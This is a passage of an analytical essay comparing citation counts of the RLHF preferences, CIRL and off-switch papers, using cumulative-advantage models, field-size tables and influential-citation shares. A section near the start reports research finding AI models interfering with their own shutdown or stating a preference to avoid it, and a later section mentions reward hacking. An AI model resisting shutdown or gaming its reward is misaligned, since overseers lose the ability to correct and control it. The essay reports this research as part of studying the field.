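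That prediction supports the second explanation, because the reviewer was judging a paper about robots and video games, years before ChatGPT. The other two reviews support it less directly. If the idea was only a small step, the paper's success probably owed more to the idea working at scale. The reviewers also raised questions that other researchers could answer with the same tasks, such as how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and why simulated answers sometimes beat the true reward.

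The reviews are weak evidence, though. There are only seven, and "a lot of attention" could mean a few hundred citations. The third reviewer of the CIRL paper also thought its model might have practical impact.

### Whether there was any shutdown resistance to measure

A related claim is that so few engineers took up the shutdown papers because no AI agent in 2016 or 2017 could understand that someone was about to switch it off. Researchers therefore had no resistance to observe and no reason to compare ways of preventing it. Since 2025, tests have found some AI models interfering with their own shutdown.

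Some of this newer work does cite the shutdown papers. *ShutdownMod* cites both, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites the off-switch paper. Two papers can't show how common this is, but they show how the citations are used. The introduction to *ShutdownMod* lists eight theoretical works from 2008 to 2024 as reasons to think that agents may resist shutdown. The list includes *Corrigibility* and Russell's book, but neither shutdown paper. The steering paper summarises the off-switch model in one sentence, then tries to make a small language model more likely to stop by changing its internal activity.

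These researchers study the same problem but don't build on the theorems. To test the off-switch paper's main prediction, someone would have to vary a model's uncertainty about its goals and see whether it deferred more when it was more uncertain. A test that only records whether a model stops can't show this.

The claim also goes too far in saying that there was nothing to measure. Leike and colleagues had a basic test for interruptibility by November 2017, and simple RL agents could fail it without understanding anything about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* also describes a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and others, in which models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Before 2025, researchers lacked evidence that the problem occurred in systems people actually used. This probably explains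 a lack of urgency better than a lack of things to measure.

### Theoretical papers that became widely cited

An obvious objection to the second explanation is that theoretical papers sometimes become very widely cited. John Nash's 1950 paper on equilibrium in games is two pages long, contains no experiments and has thousands of citations. The preferences paper itself uses a comparison formula from a 1952 statistics paper. The CIRL paper, the preferences paper and the main 2018 follow-up to each all cite Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which had only small simulated examples.

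People kept using these papers because they supplied a definition, a formula or a problem that others could work on. The CIRL paper did too, and Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, used one of its results to simplify their model of the human player. The CIRL paper has about four times as many citations as the off-switch paper, although the same four people wrote both within about a year and both are mainly theoretical. The CIRL paper defines a class of games in which other researchers can pose their own problems, while the off-switch paper analyses one game.

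This comparison suggests a better version of the second explanation, in which the important difference is how many people can use a paper, not whether it is theoretical. Setting up and solving an assistance game takes a specialist, whereas anyone who can train an RL agent can add a reward model to it. The comparison isn't clean, because the CIRL paper also came out first and had more to offer roboticists. Still, if theory itself put readers off, it would be hard to explain a fourfold gap between two theoretical papers by the same authors.

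## Third explanation: a growing field and cumulative advantage

According to the third explanation, the preferences paper leads mostly because so many people were in a position to cite it, and only partly because of its content. Research on language models grew rapidly a few years after the paper appeared, and authors tend to repeat the references they find in earlier papers. A paper that became the usual reference for human feedback just before this growth would collect thousands of citations even if it were only slightly better, or slightly better known, than its rivals. Under this explanation, chatbot makers did use the method, but the paper's 6.6-fold lead in citations greatly overstates its lead in merit.

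### How a lead grows

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of papers that already have many citations to attract more. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1976. His paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* starts with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random. If it is red, the draw counts as a success, and the player puts the ball back with an extra red one and draws again. If it is black, the game ends.

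The chance of a first success is 1/2, of a second 2/3, of a third 3/4, and so on. If 1,000 people each play with their own urn, about 500 have no successes, about 10 have at least 99, and about one has at least 999. The urns all start out the same, so these differences are due entirely to luck.

The sociologist Robert Merton had called a similar pattern the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose what they have. Price kept only the first half, because a paper loses nothing when it goes uncited. He also counted publication as a first success, because otherwise a paper with no citations could never get one. Under this rule, a paper with 19 citations is twice as likely to get the next one as a paper with 9.

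Cumulative advantage can arise even if authors never look up citation counts. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes a model by Krapivsky and Redner in which authors copy some of their references from older papers. Suppose 60 of 100 papers on human feedback cite the preferences paper and 5 cite the CIRL paper. An author who copies references from one of those 100 papers at random is 12 times as likely to pick up the preferences paper as the CIRL paper.

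Cumulative advantage can't explain the gap by itself. It favours older papers, and the preferences paper was the last of the four. On average, it also preserves the ratio between two papers' citation counts. If two papers have 300 and 100 citations, the next 400 will split about 300 to 100. Something else must have helped the preferences paper overtake the CIRL paper, possibly merit, a larger readership or luck in its first few years.

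### A formula for a paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined cumulative advantage with two other mechanisms. Papers age, because later work absorbs their ideas, and papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how new and important other researchers find them. The resulting formula for a paper's total citations at time t after publication is

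c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

- m is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang and colleagues set it to 30 and found that their results didn't depend on the choice.
- λ is the paper's relative fitness.
- μ sets how soon the citations come. The paper collects the bulk of them in a time of roughly e^μ.
- σ sets how long they keep coming.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, so it shows how far the paper is through its citation life.

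When Φ reaches 1, the total is m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on λ and m. The table compares two papers with the same μ and σ.

| Φ | Citations if λ = 3.2 | Citations if λ = 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37 | 75 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 335 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 301 | 1,246 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 706 | 4,422 | 6.3 |

The two values of λ are illustrative, chosen to land near the Longterm Wiki's totals for the CIRL and preferences papers. Fitting the formula properly would take yearly counts that aren't available. A λ that is 56 per cent higher gives an eventual total more than six times as large. The ratio between the totals also triples over time without anyone finding a new use for either paper, so a widening lead isn't enough to show that something changed in 2022.

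λ depends on how fast the literature grows as well as on a paper's merit. Wang and colleagues define it as ηβ/A, where η is the paper's fitness, β is the growth rate of the scientific literature and A is a constant. Suppose two papers have the same η, but the field that cites the first grows by 20 per cent a year and the field that cites the second by 33 per cent. If A is the same for both, the second paper's λ is about 56 per cent higher, enough to raise it from 3.2 to 5.

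The model's creators did not test this. They used one growth rate for all papers, and A would probably also differ between fields. Guo and Suo (2014) also argue, in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, that the equations were solved incorrectly. If they are right, the formula could still describe citation curves well, but there would be less reason to think that λ contains field growth in exactly this way.

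### How many papers could have cited each one

A field-normalised count is a paper's citations divided by the number of papers in the fields that could cite it. A paper cited by 100 of the 10,000 papers that could have cited it has a normalised count of 1 per cent, the same as a paper cited by 1,000 out of 100,000.

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 80,814 main-track papers at five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language and CVPR covers computer vision.

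| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | RL papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | under 340 | about 138 |
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | – |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | – |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | about 1,202 |

A dash means that no exact figure is available. The number of RL papers grew steadily, at about the same pace as the conferences, while the number of language-model papers rose at least elevenfold in three years. If 5 per cent of language-model papers had cited the preferences paper every year, it would have received at most 17 citations in 2022, 47 in 2023 and 186 in 2025, without any change in anyone's opinion of it.

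Field growth can explain the gap between the two papers only if the preferences paper has a larger pool of potential citers. If every paper at the five conferences could have cited either one, adjusting for field size divides both totals by the same number and leaves the ratio at 6.6. The CIRL paper's known citers are mostly in RL, robotics and AI safety theory, while the preferences paper is also cited by language-model researchers, which suggests that its pool is larger. The table shows the ratio under three definitions of the pools, using figures for 2025.

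| Who could cite the CIRL paper | Who could cite the preferences paper | Ratio of the pools | Gap left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 19,800 papers | all 19,800 papers | 1 | 6.6 |
| 1,202 RL papers | RL plus 3,720 language-model papers | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,202 RL papers | RL plus 30% of all papers | 5.9 | 1.1 |

The third row is there because the count of language-model papers is probably too low. Khanbayov and Kurban counted a paper only if its extracted keywords included the phrase "language model", which gives 19 per cent of papers in 2025. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models' limitations, used a language model to classify papers instead. It put the share in late 2024 at over 30 per cent of the arXiv papers it collected and 75 per cent of those from ACL.

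So differences in field size could account for anywhere from none to most of the gap. The two lower rows probably understate the gap left to explain. The citations accumulated over nine years, and in most of those years language-model papers were much rarer than in 2025. The preferences paper's pool also counts papers about both RL and language models twice, and the keyword method may have missed some RL papers, which belong in both pools. Correcting any of these would lower the ratio of the pools.

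A bigger problem is deciding who could cite a paper. Language-model researchers are in the preferences paper's pool because OpenAI adapted its method to language models. If someone had made assistance games work for chatbots in 2019, the same researchers would be in the CIRL paper's pool. Dividing by the larger pool therefore removes the effect described in the first explanation and attributes it to field size. The method may even have caused some of the field's growth, since Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that work on RLHF and related methods helped speed up RL research in 2024 and 2025.

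I think field growth explains why adoption by language-model researchers brought this paper thousands of citations rather than hundreds, but it doesn't explain why they adopted its method.

The choice of database also matters here. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI publications of all kinds in computer science, including journal articles and preprints. Its count grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or about 9 per cent a year, compared with 30 per cent a year at the five conferences. A paper whose citations grew by 20 per cent a year would therefore have outpaced the AI Index count but not the growth of the five conferences.

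Normalising could also reverse the ranking. The safety organisations in Riedel and Deibel's database produced 73 technical papers in 2019. If, hypothetically, 5 of them had cited the off-switch paper, that would be about 7 per cent. To match that share in 2025, the preferences paper would have needed citations from about 340 of the 4,922 papers in its pool (the table's second row).

### A late rise and the beauty coefficient

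The formula from *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* assumes that a paper's yearly citations rise to a single peak and then decline. Wang and colleagues say that it can't account for "second acts", such as the jump in citations to old superconductivity papers after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Another of their examples is Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks, which became popular four decades later, when network science emerged.

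Citations of the preferences paper may also have risen twice. If its citations from RL peaked around 2020 and language-model researchers began citing it after 2022, no single set of λ, μ and σ would produce both rises, and a curve fitted to the data up to 2021 would predict a decline just before the second rise. The model also assumes that the literature grows at a constant rate, which fits RL fairly well but not language models. One way round this would be to fit a separate curve to the citations from each field and add the curves together.

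The model can fit a late start, since a large μ gives a late peak, but it does worst on slow starters, the kind of paper that matters here. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, fitted it to the first 10 years of citations for 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s, then checked its predictions 50 years after publication. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation curves. The 374 slowest starters had received only 7 per cent of their citations in the first two years and didn't stand out from the rest at that point, but a paper in this group had about a 60 per cent chance of being among the most cited tenth. The model predicted their totals better than the alternatives did, but was still off by about 40 per cent on average.

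Ke and colleagues proposed measuring delayed recognition with a "beauty coefficient", B, named after "Sleeping Beauties", a nickname for papers that become popular late. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the height of the line and divide the difference by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none). B is the sum of the results.

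Take a paper that receives 2, 2, 2 and then 10 citations a year.

| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Gap | Gap ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4. A paper whose citations grow in a straight line scores 0, and one whose citations rise quickly and then level off towards their peak scores below 0. Multiplying every year's citations by ten leaves the score at 4, so B measures the shape of the curve more than its size. The straight line also dates the awakening, which is the year when citations are furthest below the line. Here that is year 2, just before the jump.

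A score of 4 is low. Across 22 million papers, the top 1 per cent started at about 33 and the top 1,000 at about 318. The highest score, 11,600, belonged to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations took off in 2002. The preferences paper is too recent to score near that. If its yearly counts had been 100 for five years and then 700, 1,100 and 1,500 (again, invented numbers), B would be about 21, below the top 1 per cent despite a fifteenfold rise. A low score for a 2017 paper is therefore weak evidence against delayed recognition.

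Cumulative advantage produces few late risers. When Ke and colleagues simulated physics citations using cumulative advantage alone, the scores covered a much smaller range than the real ones. Real awakenings often began when researchers in another discipline discovered the paper. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. A 1977 anthropology paper by Zachary went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data on a small social network as a standard test. If the preferences paper's citations took off when language-model researchers found it, its rise would look more like that of Zachary's paper than like cumulative advantage.

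### When a method is too familiar to cite

A paper's ideas can also become such common knowledge that people stop citing it. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, tried to measure the loss. Using the full text of about a million arXiv papers, they trained software to find phrases that point almost unmistakably to one topic, and to match each topic to its founding papers. They counted a "hidden citation" whenever a paper used one of these phrases without citing any of the topic's founding papers. In physics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 for every ordinary one. The chance that a paper mentioning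 a topic also cited its source fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years.

The more papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each one was to cite the source (a correlation of −0.61), whereas the number of citations the source already had made almost no difference. Much of the credit went to reviews, books and later applications. About 60 per cent of the papers with hidden citations, which mentioned the topic without citing the source, cited another paper that did cite it.

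This seems likely to happen with RLHF, since authors can mention it and cite only the InstructGPT paper, a textbook, or nothing. The same study found hidden citations for "deep RL", so the effect doesn't need decades to appear. But its data ended in January 2019, before RLHF became famous, and its method only works for phrases that point to one small set of papers. "RLHF" may not qualify, because authors credit several different papers for it. Doubling the preferences paper's 4,803 citations based on the physics average would therefore be a mistake.

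The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The CIRL and shutdown papers also lose citations, partly to Russell's book, but far fewer people discuss their ideas, so they probably lose a smaller share of their citations than the preferences paper does. If so, the gap in recorded citations understates how much more widely people use the preferences paper's method than the ideas in the other two.

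So far, the field's growth has probably outweighed the loss. Suppose 100 papers a year mention RLHF and 60 per cent of them cite the preferences paper. If 1,000 papers a year mention RLHF a few years later and only 40 per cent cite the preferences paper, its yearly citations still rise from 60 to 400. If the number of papers then stays at 1,000 and the share falls to 30 per cent, its citations drop to 300 a year, even though just as many people use the method.

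## Tests that separate the three explanations

All three explanations predict that the preferences paper would be far ahead by 2026, so the 2026 totals can't distinguish them. They differ on when the lead opened and how often other papers on the same idea or subject should have been cited. Semantic Scholar's "influential" label is another check, because an author who copies a reference out of habit uses it differently from one who builds on it.

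### When the lead opened

If chatbots caused the citation gap between the preferences paper and the CIRL paper, the gap should have opened mainly after 2022, when InstructGPT and ChatGPT were released. If the method's reusability caused it, the preferences paper should already have had a clear lead by the end of 2020, when most users of the method were probably still training simulated robots and game-playing agents. If field growth explains the rise in citations, most of that rise should also have come after 2022, but the share of eligible papers citing the preferences paper should have stayed roughly level.

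The recorded totals give some evidence of late growth. Emergent Mind's counts are undated, but the CIRL paper allows a rough estimate. It gained 109 citations between Emergent Mind's count and the Longterm Wiki's, which would take about 17 months at its average of 76 a year. That would put Emergent Mind's count at around January 2025. The preferences paper gained 2,186 citations in those 17 months, or about 1,500 a year, compared with about 370 a year over the previous seven years.

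This only works if both sites use the same database and the CIRL paper is cited at a steady rate. If the CIRL paper has been cited more often lately, the interval was shorter and citations of the preferences paper grew even faster.

Late growth doesn't rule out an early lead, and the record is thinnest for the early years. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the last two use the recorded counts.

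| Date | CIRL paper | Preferences paper, if the lead opened late | Preferences paper, if it opened early |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 250 | 250 | 600 |
| End of 2022 | 400 | 500 | 1,200 |
| About January 2025 | 615 | 2,617 | 2,617 |
| June 2026 | 724 | 4,803 | 4,803 |

Both histories fit every recorded number. In one, the papers had equal citation counts at the end of 2020, and in the other the preferences paper already had 2.4 times as many citations.

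Choosing between these explanations requires the two papers' citation totals from around the end of 2020, when Riedel and Deibel collected Google Scholar counts for their database of safety research. Their software recorded only one total per paper, without dates for the citing works, but that is enough for this test. The totals have to come from their spreadsheet because their rankings group papers by year of publication, which puts the CIRL paper under 2016 and the preferences paper under 2017. If the preferences paper led by two to one or more, that would support the reusability explanation. Equal totals would count heavily against it, although the preferences paper would still have collected citations about a third faster, since it had been out for three years instead of four.

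A clear lead in 2020 would still leave some doubt. OpenAI's researchers had already used the method on language models in 2019 and 2020, so the chatbot explanation may account for a few of the early citations. Checking this would mean finding out whether the early citing papers were about training robots or language models.

There seems to be an active line of work outside chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists applications in games, robotics, image generation and music as well as language models, and gives the preferences paper as its example for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot. It also describes work on combining several types of feedback, choosing better questions to ask people, and reusing preference data from old tasks to learn new ones faster. Each of these improves one part of the 2017 method, as the reusability explanation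 predicts. But a list of topics doesn't show how many citations they produced, or whether those citations came before 2021.

Yearly citation counts would be better than any of this. OpenAlex provides them for each paper, but according to its documentation, *Work object*, they cover only the last ten years and leave out years with no citations. Ten years is enough for the preferences paper, but for a paper from 2012 it cuts off the years before deep RL took over, which a comparison needs. Plotting the counts without filling in the missing years as zeros also makes a little-cited paper look steadier than it was. Rebuilding the series from the citing papers, as Schubert did, avoids both problems.

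Old copies of Semantic Scholar's pages might also help. If a web archive saved the two papers' pages in, say, 2019 and 2021, the copies would show dated citation totals from the same database as the wiki's. Communications of the ACM reported on three measures that Semantic Scholar introduced in 2016, including "Citation Velocity" and "Citation Acceleration", which reflect how fast citations arrive.

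### Earlier papers with the same idea

The idea of learning from comparisons was several years old by 2017. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour et al., 2011) tried it on one robot in a maze and on two robots interacting. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gave the example of swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do.

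The closest forerunner, also from 2012, is *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. In their method, an expert sees short runs of two policies from the same starting state and says which is better. They proposed two ways of choosing the questions to find the policy the expert has in mind with as few questions as possible. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" this paper. However, Wilson and colleagues relied on hand-coded features, and a program answered the questions in their experiments.

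These papers show how many citations the idea could get without deep networks and without a company later building a famous product on it. The best available figure is for *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed the whole line of work in 46 pages in the same year as the preferences paper. A listing on UPDF, a PDF software company's site, gives the survey 409 citations, and the preferences paper has almost 12 times as many. The listing is undated, but the copy is from April 2026 and its one-line summary looks like the ones Semantic Scholar generates, so the count may come from the same database as the wiki's.

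Researchers cite a survey to refer to a whole field, and some of this one's 409 citations probably come from RLHF researchers looking for background. The survey has therefore likely been cited more than any one of the earlier papers, but it is less clear that it has been cited more than all of them combined. Five papers with 200 citations each would have 1,000 in total, though many of those would come from the same citing papers.

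The comparison is evidence against the simplest form of the field-growth explanation. The survey came out in the same year, on the same subject, and had the same growing number of potential readers. If growth raised citations for everything about learning from preferences, the survey should have benefited too, but it has fewer citations than the CIRL paper. Paper Digest's ranking is also evidence against this explanation, because the NIPS 2017 papers that Christiano and colleagues outranked had as many years to benefit from the field's growth, although some had smaller audiences.

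Cumulative advantage is a slightly better explanation, but it can't explain how the preferences paper overtook Wilson's and Akrour's papers despite their head start of at least five years. The obvious reason is its deep RL results, but the paper also came from OpenAI and DeepMind, which probably got it more readers than a university robotics group would have had.

None of this separates chatbots from reusability, since the earlier papers lacked both a method that scaled and a famous product, but changes in their citations over time might. A rise in citations to Wilson and colleagues between 2018 and 2020 would suggest that deep RL researchers were following the preferences paper back to its sources. If the rise came only after 2022, language-model researchers were probably doing so instead. The wiki's database has no dated counts for the Wilson and Akrour papers.

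### A much-cited safety paper with no algorithm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Two come from giving a system the wrong objective. It may cause unwanted side effects, or it may "hack" its reward, as in the paper's cleaning robot example. A third, which the paper calls scalable supervision, arises when the right objective takes too many resources to check often. The last two are learning without dangerous experiments and coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

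Christiano and Amodei worked on both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the preferences paper, which is a natural answer to the problem of scalable supervision. But "Concrete Problems" itself offers no algorithm and no score to beat. It is still one of the most cited papers in AI safety, so a paper doesn't need a reusable method to attract a large audience.

That refutes a strong form of the reusability explanation. A weaker form, in which what matters is how many people can use a paper, holds up quite well. Anyone working on side effects or safe exploration can cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in one sentence to explain why the topic matters. DeepMind's gridworlds turned several of that paper's problems into tests, so engineers also found something in it to work on. The off-switch paper gave engineers a model of one decision.

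The paper is also a useful control for field growth, because it offered no training method for chatbot makers to adopt. Suppose its yearly citations grew fourfold between 2021 and 2025 and those of the preferences paper grew tenfold. Field growth could then explain a factor of about four, and the remaining factor of 2.5 would need another explanation, probably adoption. The control is imperfect, because ChatGPT made many more people interested in AI safety and so would have caused some of the fourfold rise too.

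A proper test needs citation counts for both papers from the same database at two dates. Riedel and Deibel's snapshot could supply the earlier counts, because they included work by organisations without a safety focus if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI. The same rule probably excludes the 2011 and 2012 papers on preferences, which were written with robots in mind.

### What the citing papers use the reference for

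Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label goes back to a complaint that citation counts treat all references equally. In 2012 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire asked why nobody used machine learning to pick out the influential ones. Lemire (2015) recounts that volunteers supplied data, a study found that software could identify influential references, and other researchers followed up with much more data. Semantic Scholar added the label in November 2015.

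Semantic Scholar's classifier uses how often a paper mentions the cited work, where the mentions fall and the surrounding words, according to a recorded talk titled *Semantic Scholar*. A paper that mentions the preferences paper once, in a background section, will usually not get the label, but one that describes the method, runs it as a baseline and discusses it again in the results probably will.

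| Paper | Citations | Highly influential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (June 2026) | 4,803 | 573 | 11.9% |
| CIRL (June 2026) | 724 | 43 | 5.9% |
| Off-switch (April 2026) | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |

For comparison, an article from EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, reported that 40 million of Semantic Scholar's 400 million citations, or 10 per cent, were highly influential. The figure is old, as the database now holds billions of citations, but it suggests that the preferences paper's share is close to normal and the other two papers' shares are low.

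If researchers cited the preferences paper mostly out of habit, the share of its citations that are influential should be lower than the CIRL paper's. It is twice as high, and with this many citations a gap of six points is far too big to be chance. The preferences paper leads by 6.6 to 1 in total citations and by 13 to 1 in influential ones. This seems to be the best evidence that its lead reflects use and not just fame.

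Most of the lead still consists of passing mentions. Without the influential citations, the preferences paper would be ahead by 4,230 to 681, or 6.2 to 1. That is unsurprising, since about nine in ten citations everywhere are not labeled influential, but it means cumulative advantage could have added substantially to the total.

According to Semantic Scholar's help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, the classifier behind the label needs the full text of the citing paper, so it can miss citations in papers whose text it lacks. This probably lowers the CIRL paper's share more, since some of its citations come from philosophy journals, while machine learning researchers usually post free preprints. But the CIRL paper's real share would reach 11.9 per cent only if Semantic Scholar lacked the text of about half the papers that cite it and of none that cite the preferences paper, which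 isn't plausible.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In their study of the measure, Dardas, Sallam and colleagues (2023) wrote that Semantic Scholar "allegedly identifies influential citations". If the classifier's error rates are the same for both papers, the measured gap between their shares is smaller than the true gap. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the citations that really matter and wrongly labels 5 per cent of passing ones as influential. The true shares would then be about 8 per cent for the preferences paper and 1 per cent for the CIRL paper.

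Mistakes that fall mostly on theoretical papers would be more serious, and there are signs of them. Wängberg, Neth, Garber and Benavoli each led a paper that starts from the off-switch model. Those papers alone would account for all four influential citations that the wiki lists for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and it would be odd if none of the other 179 citing papers relied on the model as heavily. A theorist may borrow a whole model and name its source only two or three times, while an engineer who uses a paper as a baseline names it in every set of results. Some of the difference between the shares may therefore come from how the two groups write.

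The shares also can't distinguish the chatbot explanation from the reusability explanation. Citations from work on reward models for robots and for chatbots can both be labeled influential, and the totals don't show when those citations were made. Reusability would look like the main cause if most of the 573 influential citations came from robotics and games, while chatbots would if most came from language-model papers after 2022.

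| Explanation | Prediction | Finding | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by chatbot makers | The lead opens mainly after 2022 | Citations seem to have come about four times as fast since early 2025, but the dating is a guess | Yearly counts for the preferences and CIRL papers, split by the citing papers' field |
| A reusable method | A clear lead by 2020 and a high share of influential citations | The influential share is twice the CIRL paper's; nothing shows who led in 2020 | Both papers' totals from December 2020; influential citations by year and field |
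| Field growth and cumulative advantage | Similar papers of the same age rise too, and most citations are passing ones | The 2017 survey has less than a tenth of the citations; passing mentions are the majority, but no more so than usual | Yearly counts for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the survey and the 2011–2012 papers, all from one database |
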